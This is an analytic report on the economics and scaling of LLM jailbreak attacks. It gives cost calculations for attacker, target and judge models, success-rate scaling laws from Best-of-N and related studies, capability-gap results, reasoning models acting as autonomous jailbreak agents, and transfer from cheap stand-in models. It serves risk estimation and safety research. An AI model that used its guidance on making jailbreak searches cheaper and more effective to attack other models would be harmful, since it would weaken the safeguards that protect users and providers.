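Hardware adds less than algorithms. According to Epoch AI's *Trends in AI*, the performance per dollar of AI chips has grown by 49% a year since 2023. Together with the 3-fold gain from algorithms, that would lower prices about 4.5-fold a year, just short of the 5- to 10-fold range for all models. NVIDIA's *What is the current cloud accelerator pricing landscape for LLM inference* gives a larger figure for hardware, a saving of up to tenfold per token from its latest generation of chips. It also puts the cost of running gpt-oss-120b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, at two cents per million tokens. Both figures are a seller's best case, and the second is a running cost rather than a price.

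Competition probably accounts for much of the rest. Du found a break in the price series in May 2024. That month, OpenAI released GPT-4o at $5 per million input tokens, a sixth of GPT-4's price, and the Chinese company DeepSeek entered the market at $0.14.

### Prices in 2026

Small models kept getting cheaper. On July 30, 2026, OpenAI announced an 80% price cut for its smallest model, GPT-5.6 Luna, to $0.20 per million input tokens and $1.20 per million output tokens (*Advancing the price-performance frontier with GPT‑5.6*, 2026). GPT-6 Luna followed on September 22 at half those prices or less, according to the cloud computing company Yotta Labs (2026). Across the two versions, Luna's input price fell tenfold in under two months.

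OpenAI also estimated that the July version of Luna matched year-old frontier models at roughly 6% of the price per task. If so, the price of that level of performance fell about 17-fold in a year, which is faster than Gundlach and colleagues' overall range but slower than the 31-fold they found for the highest-scoring group of models. Of the efficiency gains OpenAI described at the time, one reduced the cost of serving a model by 20%, and another made token generation over 15% more efficient. Together they would save around 30%, so most of the 80% price cut must have come from earlier savings or a lower profit margin.

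The price of Anthropic's smallest model rose for two generations before it fell. Willison (2025), in *Introducing Claude Haiku 4.5*, traced it from $0.25 and $1.25 per million tokens for Claude 3 Haiku to $0.80 and $4 for the next version and $1 and $5 in October 2025. Anthropic's *Claude Haiku 5.5* now lists $0.10 and $0.50, a tenth of those prices, for prompts of up to 100,000 tokens.

Flagship prices have not fallen consistently. ModelPricing's *OpenAI API Pricing* lists GPT-5, from 2025, at $1.25 and $10 per million input and output tokens, and the later GPT-5.5 at $5 and $30. GPT-6 Astra arrived in September 2026 at $10 and $50, and its successor costs $8 and $40. Anthropic's top price fell from $15 and $75 for Claude Opus 4.1 in October 2025 to $8 and $40 for Fable 5.2. In May 2026, the investor Tunguz said that Google, OpenAI and Anthropic had three very different pricing strategies,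 and that Google was raising the price of all its models.

Google has also been ending promotions. The effective price of Gemini 4 Argon doubled on December 1, according to Google Cloud, and Google will double the price of Gemini 3.8 Flash on January 1, 2027. The table shows list prices in early December 2026, except for the open-weight Gemma 4 31B, whose price comes from a May listing by LM Market Cap, a price comparison site. The last column gives the price of one try with 1,000 input tokens, 1,000 output tokens and no hidden reasoning.

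| Model | Input, per million tokens | Output, per million tokens | One try |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 31B (open-weight) | $0.12 | $0.37 | 0.05 cents |
| GPT-6 Luna, Claude Haiku 5.5 | $0.10 | $0.50 | 0.06 cents |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | $0.75 | $3.75 | 0.45 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Sol | $2 | $10 | 1.2 cents |
| Gemini 4 Argon | $4 | $20 | 2.4 cents |
| GPT-6.2 Astra, Claude Fable 5.2 | $8 | $40 | 4.8 cents |

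List prices may not reflect the full change in cost when a developer changes how its models split text into tokens. Anthropic notes that Claude Opus 4.7 and later models may use up to 35% more tokens for the same text. At an unchanged price per token, the same jailbreak attempt could cost up to 35% more.

### The three prices an attacker pays

An attacker may have to pay for an attacker model, a target model and a judge. The cost of the attacker model and the judge follows the quality-adjusted price, because the attacker can switch to any cheaper model that does the job. For simple work, though, that price may not have much further to fall. In the lowest-scoring group of models that Gundlach and colleagues studied, prices fell only 1.7-fold a year.

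Unless the target is an open-weight model that several hosts offer, its developer sets the price, which need not follow the developer's costs. In early 2025, DeepSeek charged $0.55 per million input tokens for its reasoning model R1, while OpenAI charged $15 for o1. Du takes the gap as evidence that the extra charge for reasoning reflected market power rather than cost. DeepSeek's costs may also have been lower, but either way, someone who wanted to jailbreak o1 had to pay OpenAI's price.

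FAR.AI's cost formula counts only the target's tokens, so cheaper attacker models and judges don't lower its estimates, even though they make adaptive searches cheaper.

### One search at three dates

A search of 10,000 attempts shows how the three prices combine. In each attempt, the attacker model reads 2,000 tokens and writes a 1,000-token prompt. The target reads the prompt and replies with 1,000 tokens. The judge then reads 2,000 tokens and writes 100. The number of attempts is fixed, so the example isolates the effect of price and leaves out any change in safeguards.

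If the attacker model and the judge must both be at least as good as GPT-4, then in 2023 both had to be GPT-4 itself, which cost $30 per million input tokens and $60 per million output tokens. By 2025, Gemini 2.0 Flash was good enough and cost about $0.10 and $0.40. In late 2026, GPT-6 Luna costs $0.10 and $0.50. The cheap target model in 2023 was GPT-3.5 Turbo, at $2 per million tokens for both input and output.

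| | 2023 | 2025 | Late 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attacker model and judge | $1,860 (GPT-4) | $8.40 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | $9.50 (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Cheap target | $40 (GPT-3.5 Turbo) | $5 (Gemini 2.0 Flash) | $6 (GPT-6 Luna) |
| Flagship target | $900 (GPT-4) | $112.50 (GPT-5) or $900 (Claude Opus 4.1) | $480 (GPT-6.2 Astra or Claude Fable 5.2) |
| Total with cheap target | $1,900 | $13.40 | $15.50 |
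| Total with flagship target | $2,760 | $120.90 or $908.40 | $489.50 |

Between 2023 and late 2026, the search became about 120 times cheaper against a cheap target model but only 5.6 times cheaper against a flagship model. Most of the saving on the flagship search came from the attacker model and judge. The cost of running the flagship itself fell by less than half and now makes up 98% of the total, so the search would still cost $480 even if the attacker model and judge were free.

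The size of the fall depends on the assumption that the attacker model and judge had to be GPT-4 in 2023. If GPT-3.5 Turbo had been good enough, they would have cost $102 instead of $1,860. The search would then have become about 9 times cheaper by late 2026 against a cheap target, and about twice as cheap against a flagship.

Almost all of the fall came before 2026. From 2025 to late 2026, the cost of the attacker model and judge rose slightly, because Luna's output price is higher than Gemini 2.0 Flash's. Luna is much more capable, so the attacker may need fewer attempts, but the example can't show this. An attacker who needs only GPT-4-level capability might pay less than these list prices. At the running cost NVIDIA gives for gpt-oss-120b, the 51 million tokens used by the attacker model and judge would cost about $1, though few attackers could run hardware that efficiently.

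The cost of a search depends more on which flagship it targets than on the date. In 2025, the same search cost over seven times as much against Claude Opus 4.1 as against GPT-5. Against OpenAI's successive flagships, the cost fell by 96% and then rose fourfold, while the cost of querying Anthropic's flagship as the target roughly halved from 2025 to 2026.

### Longer reasoning and discounts

Hidden reasoning can wipe out most of the savings on a flagship. If the target spends 5,000 tokens reasoning in each attempt, the late-2026 search uses another 50 million output tokens. That adds $2,000 on either flagship, bringing the total to about $2,490. The same search cost $2,760 against GPT-4, which didn't reason in this way. On Luna, the extra reasoning adds $25. Gundlach and colleagues similarly found that although the price of reaching a given benchmark score fell quickly, the cost of running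 a benchmark stayed flat or rose because newer models were larger and reasoned for longer.

Half-price processing would cut the bill for GPT-6.2 Astra without reasoning from $480 to $240. OpenAI also takes 30% off eligible background requests that can wait up to two hours and 40% off those that can wait up to eight. An attacker testing a fixed list of candidates can easily accept the wait, since they can send all the prompts at once. In an adaptive search, each prompt depends on the previous reply, so 20 rounds with an eight-hour wait could take almost a week. Cheaper cached input would save little in this example, because input makes up only $80 of the $480.

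### When a cheap model will do

All of this assumes the attacker needs the newest flagship model. An attacker who needs only a fixed level of capability can switch to smaller models as they catch up. If OpenAI's estimate for Luna is right, a small model could do by mid-2026 what had required a frontier model in mid-2025. Querying the target would then cost $6 instead of $480 at late-2026 prices, provided the small model's safeguards were no harder to break.

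The gap can close even faster for some kinds of work. OpenAI reports that GPT-5.6 Luna outperformed Claude Fable 5 on Agents' Last Exam, a test of professional work, at an estimated cost per task nearly 99% lower. Fable 5 was one of the two models that FAR.AI failed to break in July, and its high price per attempt helped make a long search against it expensive. By the end of that month, Luna had removed that price barrier for the tasks it does as well. An attacker using Luna would still face whatever safeguards OpenAI has put on it, but FAR.AI's July results don't cover those because it tested only flagships.

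## How success grows with the number of attempts

When the price of an attempt falls tenfold, an attacker with a fixed budget can make ten times as many attempts. How much the extra attempts help depends on why the earlier ones failed. If they failed by chance, ten times as many attempts will succeed on most of the remaining requests. But if some requests are much harder to jailbreak than others, the easy ones succeed early and most of the new attempts go to the hard ones, so success grows much more slowly.

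### Equal and unequal chances

Suppose every attempt on every request has the same chance of success, *p*, and no attempt affects any other. The chance that *N* attempts all fail is (1 − *p*)^*N*. The attack success rate (ASR) within *N* attempts is therefore:

ASR = 1 − (1 − *p*)^*N*

If an attack succeeds on 10% of requests within 10 attempts, *p* is about 1.05%. The success rate then reaches 65% at 100 attempts and nearly 100% at 1,000.

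Now suppose the requests fall into four equal groups, with chances of success per attempt of 1 in 10, 1 in 100, 1 in 1,000 and 1 in 10,000. The attack succeeds on 19% of requests within 10 attempts, 43% within 100, 68% within 1,000 and 91% within 10,000. With each tenfold increase in attempts, the attack succeeds on most requests in roughly one more group. If every request had the average chance of 2.8% instead, the attack would succeed on 94% of them within 100 attempts.

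Real requests vary in difficulty more smoothly than this, and a power law often approximates the resulting curve:

−ln(ASR) = *aN*^(−*b*)

*a* sets the starting level and *b* sets how fast success grows. An attack that succeeds on 10% of requests at 10 attempts, with *b* = 0.3, has an *a* of about 4.6. Its success rate is about 32% at 100 attempts and 56% at 1,000. With this value of *b*, making ten times as many attempts raises the success rate to almost exactly its square root.

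The table compares the two formulas. The cost column uses the earlier example price of 4.8 cents per attempt on a flagship model and assumes the attacker uses every attempt.

| Attempts per request | Cost per request | Success with equal chances | Success under the power law (*b* = 0.3) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | $0.48 | 10% | 10% |
| 100 | $4.80 | 65% | 32% |
| 1,000 | $48 | over 99.9% | 56% |
| 10,000 | $480 | over 99.9% | 75% |

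The gap is largest for an attacker who wants nearly every request answered. If every request has the same chance of success on each attempt, reaching 95% takes 285 attempts per request, or about $14. Under the power law, it takes about 3.2 million attempts per request, or $154,000, and would still cost $15,400 after a tenfold price cut.

### The power law in Best-of-N jailbreaking

In *Best-of-N Jailbreaking* (2024), Hughes, Price and colleagues found the power law by experiment. They sent up to 10,000 randomly altered versions of each of 159 harmful requests to eight text models, including GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Gemini 1.5 Pro and Llama 3 8B. Claude 3.5 Sonnet complied with 0.6% of the unaltered requests when asked once. The attack against it succeeded on 41% of requests within 100 attempts and 78% within 10,000, which implies a *b* of about 0.28, close to the value in the table. The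 figures for GPT-4o, 50% and 89%, imply about 0.39.

To test the law's forecasts, they fitted it to the first 1,000 attempts and predicted the success rate at 10,000. The forecasts for text missed by 4.4 percentage points on average, or 4.6 points when tests with images and audio were included. The forecasts were consistently too low for the models with the highest final success rates, and on GPT-4o success grew slightly faster than a power law.

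A better technique can save an attacker more than a large price cut. When Hughes and colleagues combined Best-of-N with another published jailbreak, the number of attempts needed to reach a 74% success rate on Claude 3.5 Sonnet fell from about 6,000 to 274, a 22-fold reduction. The saving in money would be smaller because the combined prompts were much longer.

### Forecasting from a small sample

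Just over a year later, *Statistical Estimation of Adversarial Risk in Large Language Models under Best-of-N Sampling* (Feng, Liu and colleagues, 2026) explained how such a law could arise. After *N* attempts, the unbroken requests are mostly those whose chance of success per attempt is below about 1 in *N*. If the share of requests with a chance below *x* is proportional to *x*^α for small *x*, the share still unbroken falls in proportion to *N*^(−α). A small α means many requests are nearly unbreakable, so extra attempts achieve little.

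Their method, SABER, assumes that the chances follow a Beta distribution, a flexible family of curves for quantities between 0 and 1. It estimates α from *n* attempts on each request and then predicts success at a larger number, *N*:

ASR at *N* = 1 − (1 − ASR at *n*) × (*n*/*N*)^α

When success is close to 100%, this is nearly the same as the power law that Hughes and colleagues fitted, with α in place of *b*. The two differ at lower success rates. In the running example, a Beta distribution with α = 0.3 and 10% success at 10 attempts gives 39% at 100 attempts and 68% at 1,000, while the original power law gives 32% and 56%. These figures use the full Beta calculation because the short formula above is accurate only for larger *N*. An exponent is therefore of little use to someone who doesn't know which law it belongs to.

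Feng and colleagues tested SABER on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct and GPT-4.1-mini, with three attacks and two judges. Using 100 attempts per request, SABER predicted the success rate at 1,000 attempts with an average error of 1.66 percentage points. A simpler method, which treats each request's observed success rate as its true chance, had an average error of 12.04 points. The simpler method's main flaw is that if a request has no successes in 100 attempts, it predicts none in any number of attempts. For random text changes against GPT-4.1-mini, the true rate was 92.6% under one judge, while SABER predicted 89.4% and the simpler method 77.2%.

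SABER can also estimate how many attempts a given success rate requires. For random text changes against Llama, it predicted 466 attempts to reach 95%, and the actual number was 484. Its other two published estimates were 382 attempts (actual 320) and 197 attempts (actual 223). These errors are small compared with the uncertainty about token prices a year ahead.

Like He and colleagues, Feng and colleagues found that the best attack depends on the number of attempts. A model trained to write attacking text did better than random changes on the first attempt against GPT-4.1-mini, but random changes had overtaken it by 15 attempts. At 1,000 attempts, random changes had a success rate of 92.6%, compared with 75.2% for the trained model.

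The Beta distribution also gives the chance that the next attempt will succeed after a run of failures. In the running example, the first attempt on a random request has about a 1 in 81 chance of success. After 100 failures on that request, the chance falls to 1 in 415, because each failure makes it more likely that the request is a hard one. After 1,000 failures it is 1 in 3,400. At 4.8 cents per attempt, the cost of the next attempt divided by its chance of success rises from $3.90 to $20 and then to $164. A tenfold price cut would lower the last figure to $16, which might make it worthwhile to resume a search that was not worth continuing at the old price.

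### Whether the power law lasts

In June 2026, researchers writing for Harvard's Kempner Institute reported that a strong enough attack breaks the power law. Halder, Banerjee and Pehlevan (2026), in *Jailbreak Scaling Laws for Large Language Models*, drew many replies to harmful requests, with and without added text designed to weaken the model's refusals. Their formula for the share of requests that survive *k* attempts is:

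1 − ASR ≈ *C* × *k*^(−ν) × *e*^(−μ*k*)

The value of μ depends on the safest requests. If some requests stay almost perfectly safe under the attack, μ is zero and only the power law remains. If even the safest request has a minimum chance of an unsafe reply, μ is above zero and the exponential factor eventually dominates. With a minimum chance of 1%, for example, the exponential factor alone cuts the attack's failure rate more than 20,000-fold by 1,000 attempts.

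Halder and colleagues tested Llama and OLMo models and GPT-4.5. The entry *Prompt Length Exponential Jailbreak* in the database of Promptfoo, a security company, also lists Llama 3 70B. The curve for the small Llama-3.2-3B-Instruct under attack bent sharply away from a power law, while GPT-4.5's stayed close to one. If that difference holds more widely, each extra attempt helps an attacker much more against a weak model than against a strong one. Halder and colleagues support the crossover with the shape of the curves but give no forecast errors like those for SABER, so it is harder to judge how well their formula predicts success at larger numbers of attempts.

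*Escaping Alignment* (Biroli, 2026) disputes both the fixed power law and this explanation of the crossover. Its model borrows from the physics of particles escaping from traps. In this model, the chance that an altered prompt draws an unsafe reply is *e*^(−*A* − *B*/*T*), capped at 1. *A* is a barrier fixed for each request, *B* is a further barrier that varies randomly between altered versions of the request, and *T* is the temperature, a setting that controls how random the language model's replies are. Five numbers describe how *A* and *B* vary across requests.

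In this model, nearly unbreakable requests are rarer than a power law requires, so the exponent keeps rising as attempts increase. Biroli found that it rose from 0.1 at two attempts to above 2 somewhere between 100 and 1,000 attempts. Doubling the attempts cuts the share of unbroken requests by 7% when the exponent is 0.1 and by 75% when it is 2. Under a power law, the exponent can rise at first but should then level off, and Biroli found no sign that it did. The low forecasts by Hughes and colleagues for the most vulnerable models are consistent with a continuing rise.

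Biroli fitted the model to five open-weight language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters and tested its long-range forecasts on two of them, Qwen2.5-3B-Instruct and Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct. The forecasts used data from up to 100 altered prompts per request to predict the share of requests for which every attempt would fail, for up to 10,000 attempts. They were typically off by a factor of about 1.2, while SABER's Beta distribution was off by 1.7 on the smaller model and 1.9 on the larger. A plain power law was off by a factor of 1.4 to 20, depending on the judge.

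These factors exaggerate the practical difference. On the 3B model, Biroli's and SABER's predictions diverge only when fewer than one request in a thousand remains unbroken, and an attacker would hardly notice whether that share was 0.1% or 0.2%. Most of the experiments also added noise to the model's internal representation of the prompt, which a customer of a hosted model can't do. However, Biroli found the same structure with ordinary changes to the text.

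Biroli argues that any finite list of requests would produce a crossover. Every list has a hardest request, and once there are enough attempts to break that one too, the few remaining failures follow the formula for equal chances. When Biroli drew samples of different sizes from the same 400 requests, the curve left the power-law-like path later for the larger samples, as this explanation predicts. That is good evidence about Biroli's own data, but it doesn't rule out that the attacks Halder and colleagues used also made the safest requests less safe. The dispute matters most to someone estimating risk across thousands of possible requests. An attacker with one request faces a fixed chance on each attempt, so the formula for equal chances is correct, though the attacker doesn't know *p*.

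Wang, Balashankar and Chandrasekaran (2026), in *Systematic Scaling Analysis of Jailbreak Attacks in Large Language Models*, measured effort in computation instead of attempts. They tested four kinds of attack on several model families and sizes, and fitted a saturating exponential to the results. In its simplest form, such a curve is:

success = *S* × (1 − *e*^(−*C*/*C*₀))

*C* is the computation spent, *C*₀ sets how quickly returns diminish, and *S* is a ceiling. With a ceiling of 60%, success is 38% when *C* equals *C*₀ and 57% when it equals three times *C*₀. A further tenfold increase adds only 3 percentage points. A power law has no ceiling below 100%. Wang and colleagues found that attacks which rewrite prompts tend to use computation more efficiently than optimisation-based ones, and that misinformation was typically easier to obtain than other harmful content. How much an attacker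 gains from cheaper computation therefore depends on the method and the request.

### Where extrapolation fails

More attempts can't help if the chance of success is zero. In the comparison by He and colleagues, an attack called Rainbow Teaming succeeded on 96% of 200 requests against Llama-3.1-8B within 100 calls, but on none against one of OpenAI's open-weight gpt-oss models. When Ehghaghi and colleagues optimised attacks on a small model and tried them on a larger one, success rose quickly to 15% and then stopped rising. They attribute this ceiling to the quality of the attack and the strength of the target, not to a lack of computation.

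But a test with no successes doesn't show that the chance of success is zero. The gpt-oss result covers 20,000 calls, none of which succeeded. If the calls were independent and equally likely to succeed, this result is still compatible, at 95% confidence, with a success chance as high as 0.015% per call. At that rate, 10,000 attempts on one request would have a 78% chance of at least one success. A test that is large by research standards can therefore miss a weakness that becomes affordable to exploit as inference prices fall.

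The formulas also assume that the attempts differ. *Depth, Not Breadth* (2026) points out that attempts only differ if there is some randomness in the prompt, the target or its defences. If an attack has eight fixed prompts and the target always gives the same reply to the same text, the ninth attempt will repeat an earlier one. The paper recommends checking how many distinct replies the attempts produce. In its own main tests, 97% to 100% of replies were distinct. The formulas also don't fit attacks that learn from earlier replies, because each attempt changes the next one's chance of success.

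Judges' errors also accumulate with repeated attempts. FAR.AI's judge wrongly marked 2.3% of failed attempts as successes. If those errors were independent, a request that never yielded a harmful answer would have a 21% chance of at least one false success within 10 attempts and a 90% chance within 100. A constant error rate also gives every request a minimum apparent chance of success. That is the condition for an exponential crossover in the formula of Halder and colleagues, so a poor judge could produce a crossover even if the safeguards never failed.

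In Biroli's data, the measured success rate depends heavily on the judge. One judge flagged 4.4% of replies as unsafe and the other 0.3%. When people checked a sample from the 3B model without seeing the judges' verdicts, they agreed with only 14% of the first judge's flags and 79% of the second's. Under the first judge, even the hardest request drew an unsafe reply from that model within about 100 attempts. Biroli's fitted law predicts that this would take about 20,000 attempts under the second judge. With stricter labels, up to 43 of the 400 requests drew no unsafe reply in all 10,000 attempts.

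False positives can also make an attack look weaker than it is. In the Best-of-N experiments, the search on a request stopped when the judge classified a response as a success. If a person later rejected that classification, the request counted as a failure, although further attempts might have worked. Hughes and colleagues think this explains why success rates on Claude 3 Opus and Llama 3 seemed to level off.

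Extra attempts may add little success against weak models. All three attacks that Ehghaghi and colleagues tested succeeded on every request within ten queries against the version of Tulu3 that had no safety training. In Feng and colleagues' tests, one attack on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct reached a success rate of 94% within 20 attempts and 99% within 1,000, so 50 times as many attempts added only 5 percentage points. A price cut makes such a model cheaper to attack but hardly raises the success rate.

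Best-of-N can succeed on many requests without finding a universal jailbreak, because it searches separately for each one. The prompts it finds are unreliable even when reused on the same request. When Hughes and colleagues sent successful text prompts again, the prompts worked between 15% and 46% of the time, depending on the model.

The success of a search for a universal jailbreak depends on the share of candidates that are universal. Because all the candidates face the same model and the same set of requests, the formula for equal chances fits this search quite well. On Gemini 3.1 Pro, 18 of FAR.AI's 1,000 random candidates were universal in at least one domain. Testing 10 such candidates would find a universal jailbreak about 17% of the time, and testing 100 would find one about 84% of the time. A tenfold price cut therefore raises the success rate much more here than in a search for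 separate answers that follows the power law, where the same cut would raise a 17% success rate to about 41%. On Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol, the share may be zero, in which case extra attempts would not help.

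## Using cheap models to attack stronger ones

How often jailbreak attempts succeed depends partly on which model writes them. At late-2026 prices, a small model can write thousands of jailbreak prompts for a few dollars, so it matters whether a cheap model can jailbreak a much more capable one. One large study found that attacks mostly fail once the target is clearly more capable than the attacker. Another reported 97% success with attackers that were fairly cheap to run.

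### The capability gap

Panfilov, Kassianik and colleagues (2025), in *Capability-Based Scaling Trends for LLM-Based Red-Teaming*, tested more than 600 pairs of attacker and target models. The attackers were 22 open-weight models with 0.5 to 72 billion parameters. The 29 targets also included closed models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic. They tested each pair on 50 harmful requests from HarmBench, using up to four published attacks, such as PAIR and TAP, in which one model writes prompts for another. Each attack had up to 25 attempts per request, and the result for a pair is the success rate of its best attack.

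The study measured capability by the score on MMLU-Pro, a harder version of the MMLU general-knowledge test. Averaged over all targets, an attacker's success rose almost linearly with its score. Models with higher scores were also harder to attack. The strongest attacker scored about 62%. Success fell gradually as the target's score approached that level and rapidly above it.

To put both effects into one formula, Panfilov and colleagues defined the capability gap with the logit, the transformation that Gundlach and colleagues applied to benchmark scores:

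gap = logit(attacker's score) − logit(target's score)

The gap is zero if the two models score the same and negative if the target scores higher. For each target they fitted a straight line:

logit(attack success rate) = *k* × gap + *b*

A straight line in logits becomes an S-shaped curve in percentages, so the success rate changes slowly at both ends and quickly in the middle. The median line across targets had *k* = 1.73 and *b* = −0.79. The table applies this median line to a target that scores 80%.

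| Attacker's score | Capability gap | Predicted success within 25 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 40% | −1.79 | 2% |
| 60% | −0.98 | 8% |
| 80% | 0 | 31% |
| 90% | 0.81 | 65% |

A version of the curve fitted only to targets from the Qwen2.5 family closely matched the results for closed reasoning models, all of which scored higher than every attacker in the study. The curve is less informative for gaps below −3.5, where the median line predicts a success rate of about 0.1% but Panfilov and colleagues report only that success never exceeded 20%.

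Benchmark scores are also an imperfect measure of how well a model defends itself. Four early Llama models were much harder to break than their scores predicted, probably because of how Meta trained them for safety, while later Llama models followed the general trend. Near the top of the scale, small differences in score also produce large differences in predicted attack success. Panfilov and colleagues assumed a score of 89.8% for a human attacker to forecast how people will do against future models. On the median line, that attacker has a 31% success rate against an equally capable target and 11% against one that scores 95%. A difference of about five points on a multiple-choice test therefore cuts the forecast by nearly two thirds, which seems like a lot of weight to put on such a test.

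General capability may not be the best measure of attacking skill. Attackers' success tracked their scores on the social-science parts of MMLU-Pro more closely than those on science and engineering, and Panfilov and colleagues speculate that psychological insight and persuasiveness matter. They also warn that a model trained specifically to attack could do much better than its general score suggests. However, such training can quickly become less effective against newer models. The trained attacker in *GPT-Red* (2026) succeeded up to nearly twice as often on earlier GPT-5 models as on later ones.

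The judge mattered much less than the attacker. When Panfilov and colleagues kept the attacker fixed and varied the judge that guided it, the success rate within 25 attempts barely changed. A better judge helped only to pick out the most promising prompt. An attacker can therefore use a cheap judge during the search, but still needs some way to find the one useful reply among 25.

### What the 97% success rate counts

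In *Large reasoning models are autonomous jailbreak agents*, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2026) used four reasoning models to try to jailbreak other models: DeepSeek-R1, Gemini 2.5 Flash, Grok 3 Mini and Qwen3 235B. Each attacker held a ten-turn conversation with each of nine targets about each of 70 harmful requests, with no human intervention after the initial instructions. Three judge models scored every reply from 0 to 5, where 5 meant guidance detailed enough for a layperson to follow.

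The overall success rate was 97.14%, with 68 of the 70 requests drawing a top-scoring reply in at least one conversation. Each request was tried with 36 pairings and ten replies per conversation, so it had 360 chances to succeed. The share of individual replies with top scores ranged from 2.31% in the drugs category to 7.89% in the cybercrime category. If each of 360 replies had an independent 2.31% chance, at least one success would be almost certain. Replies within a conversation are not independent, but this calculation illustrates how the overall rate can be near 100% even when many pairings usually fail.

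Results for individual targets are more useful, and the table gives them for seven of the nine. A request counts as a success if any of the four attackers obtained a top-scoring reply.

| Target | Requests answered, out of 70 | Share |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3 | 63 | 90% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | 50 | 71% |
| Qwen3 30B | 50 | 71% |
| GPT-4o | 43 | 61% |
| o4-mini | 24 | 34% |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 23 | 33% |
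| Claude 4 Sonnet | 2 | 3% |

Even these figures favor the attacker, since each request had 40 chances per target. In the preprint of the same title, Hagendorff, Derner and Oliver (2025) give a 95% confidence interval of 0.8% to 9.8% for Claude 4 Sonnet, so the small sample does not explain its lead over the other targets.

The attackers differed almost as much. DeepSeek-R1 obtained a top-scoring reply from at least one target on 63 requests, Grok 3 Mini on 61, Gemini 2.5 Flash on 50 and Qwen3 235B on only 9. Qwen3 often revealed its strategy to the target, or slipped out of its role and began to argue against the harmful request.

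In one control experiment, the researchers put the 70 requests to the targets directly. Even the most compliant model, DeepSeek-V3, gave a top-scoring reply to only three, so the high success rates depended on the attackers' conversations with the targets. In a second control, DeepSeek-V3, which is not a reasoning model, served as the attacker on ten of the requests, and only 4 of 900 replies got the top score. Hagendorff and colleagues conclude that advanced reasoning is essential for high success rates. That conclusion is probably too general, because it rests on one non-reasoning attacker, and the older non-reasoning models in the study by Panfilov and colleagues broke many targets with the help of purpose-built attack software. Reasoning models may need less of that software.

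A simple defence also worked well against this kind of attack. The researchers added a fixed safety reminder to every message sent to the target and used DeepSeek-R1 to attempt ten of the requests. Only 5 of 900 prompts drew a top-scoring reply. They did not measure how much the reminder would hinder ordinary users.

### How far the two studies conflict

The studies' results conflict mostly because Panfilov and colleagues report success for one attacker against one target, while the 97% figure pools all 36 pairings.

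The second study also contains little evidence about weak attackers. Its attackers were recent reasoning models, and Hagendorff and colleagues describe the jailbroken targets as mostly less capable or earlier models, and in some cases as models of the same generation. They did not calculate capability gaps, so their pairings can't be placed on the curve. But the curve would predict a high success rate for strong attackers against weaker or similar targets.

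In the study, Gemini 2.5 Flash was a competent attacker even though it cost between an eighth and a quarter as much per token as GPT-4o in 2025. A model's price depends on its size, its age and its developer's strategy as well as its capability, so an attacker can often find a model that is much cheaper than the target without being much worse.

Capability can't explain all of these differences. Llama 3.1 70B resisted attacks about as well as o4-mini, a newer reasoning model, and the gap between Claude 4 Sonnet and the other targets looks too large to come from general knowledge. *The Target Agent Is Its Own Best Critic but a Poor Proposer* (Kang, Rawls and colleagues, 2026) removed the capability gap between attacker and target by using the same model for both. The targets were agents, programs in which a model takes actions with software tools, and an attack succeeded only if the agent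 completed a specified malicious task in a simulated workplace. Overall success ranged from 46% to 63%, depending on how the researchers divided the attacking work between separate sessions of the model.

Attacks that directly gave the agent a malicious instruction succeeded on 38% to 44% of tasks for Gemini 3.1 Pro and on 57% to 86% for GPT-5.1, although the capability gap between attacker and target was zero in every case. Differences in safeguards, in the software around each model and in each model's willingness to play the attacker could all have contributed, and the experiment doesn't separate them. These rates can't be compared with the 31% that the median line gives for equal models, because the tasks and the test of success are so different.

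*Governing Execution Risk in Agentic AI Systems* (2026) compares attacks on targets inside and outside the attacking model's own family. Success depended more on the attacking model's capability than on whether the two models shared a family. Someone who wants to break a closed model therefore doesn't seem to need a model from the same family, which removes one possible obstacle to using the best open-weight model available.

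### Where the money goes

Liu, Long and colleagues (2025), in *The Trojan Example*, published an unusually clear breakdown of costs in October 2025. In their attack, Gemini 2.5 Flash rewrites a prompt and GPT-4o answers it, for several rounds if necessary. Each round costs about $0.00010 for the attacker model and $0.00358 for the target, after a one-off $0.00014 for preparation. Five rounds cost:

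$0.00014 + 5 × ($0.00010 + $0.00358) ≈ $0.0185

The total is under two cents, excluding the judge, and the target, GPT-4o, accounts for about 97% of it. GPT-4o's tokens cost four to eight times as much as the attacker model's, but its share of each round's cost is 36 times as large because it also processes and writes far more text.

A free attacker model would lower the bill from 1.85 cents to 1.79. An attacker model that cost the same but needed three rounds instead of five would lower it to 1.12 cents. A better model probably wouldn't achieve that in this attack, because Liu and colleagues found that the choice of attacker model hardly mattered. The model only had to do simple rewriting, and the attack's success otherwise came from the method. The attack is also an exception to the capability-gap curve, which describes attacks where the attacker model has to work out what to try next.

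In those attacks, paying more for the attacker model can be worthwhile. Suppose that in each round the attacker model reads 2,000 tokens and writes 1,000, and the target is a flagship that costs 4.8 cents per try. A round costs 4.87 cents with GPT-6 Luna as the attacker and 6.2 cents with GPT-6.2 Sol, whose tokens cost 20 times as much. Using Sol saves money if it needs at least 22% fewer rounds. If the target is Luna itself, at 0.06 cents per try, switching the attacker from Luna to Sol raises the cost of a round from 0.13 to 1.46 cents, so Sol would have to need over 90% fewer rounds to save money.

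The curve gives a rough estimate of how much a better attacker model could save. Against a target that scores 80%, replacing an attacker that scores 60% with one that scores 80% raises predicted success within 25 attempts from 8% to 31%. If every attempt were equally likely to succeed, the chance per attempt would rise from 0.3% to 1.5%, and the better attacker would need less than a quarter as many queries. That assumption is crude, but the saving is far larger than any from a price cut on an attacker model that accounts for 2% or 3% of the bill. Cheaper inference therefore helps someone attacking a flagship mainly by letting them buy a better attacker model for a trivial sum.

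### Preparing an attack on a different model

An attacker can avoid most of the cost of querying the target model by developing the attack on a small open-weight model and sending only the finished prompts to the target. The target's provider then sees a few queries instead of the whole search. This works only if the attack transfers, meaning that prompts that jailbreak the small model also jailbreak the target.

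Using a smaller stand-in could save a lot of compute for attacks that need a model's internals. Ehghaghi and colleagues count one step of GCG, the suffix search described earlier, as 131 passes through the model, plus a smaller amount of compute for generating and judging a reply. With 100 tokens of text, those passes take about 13 trillion FLOPs on a stand-in with 0.5 billion parameters and 210 trillion on a model with 8 billion.

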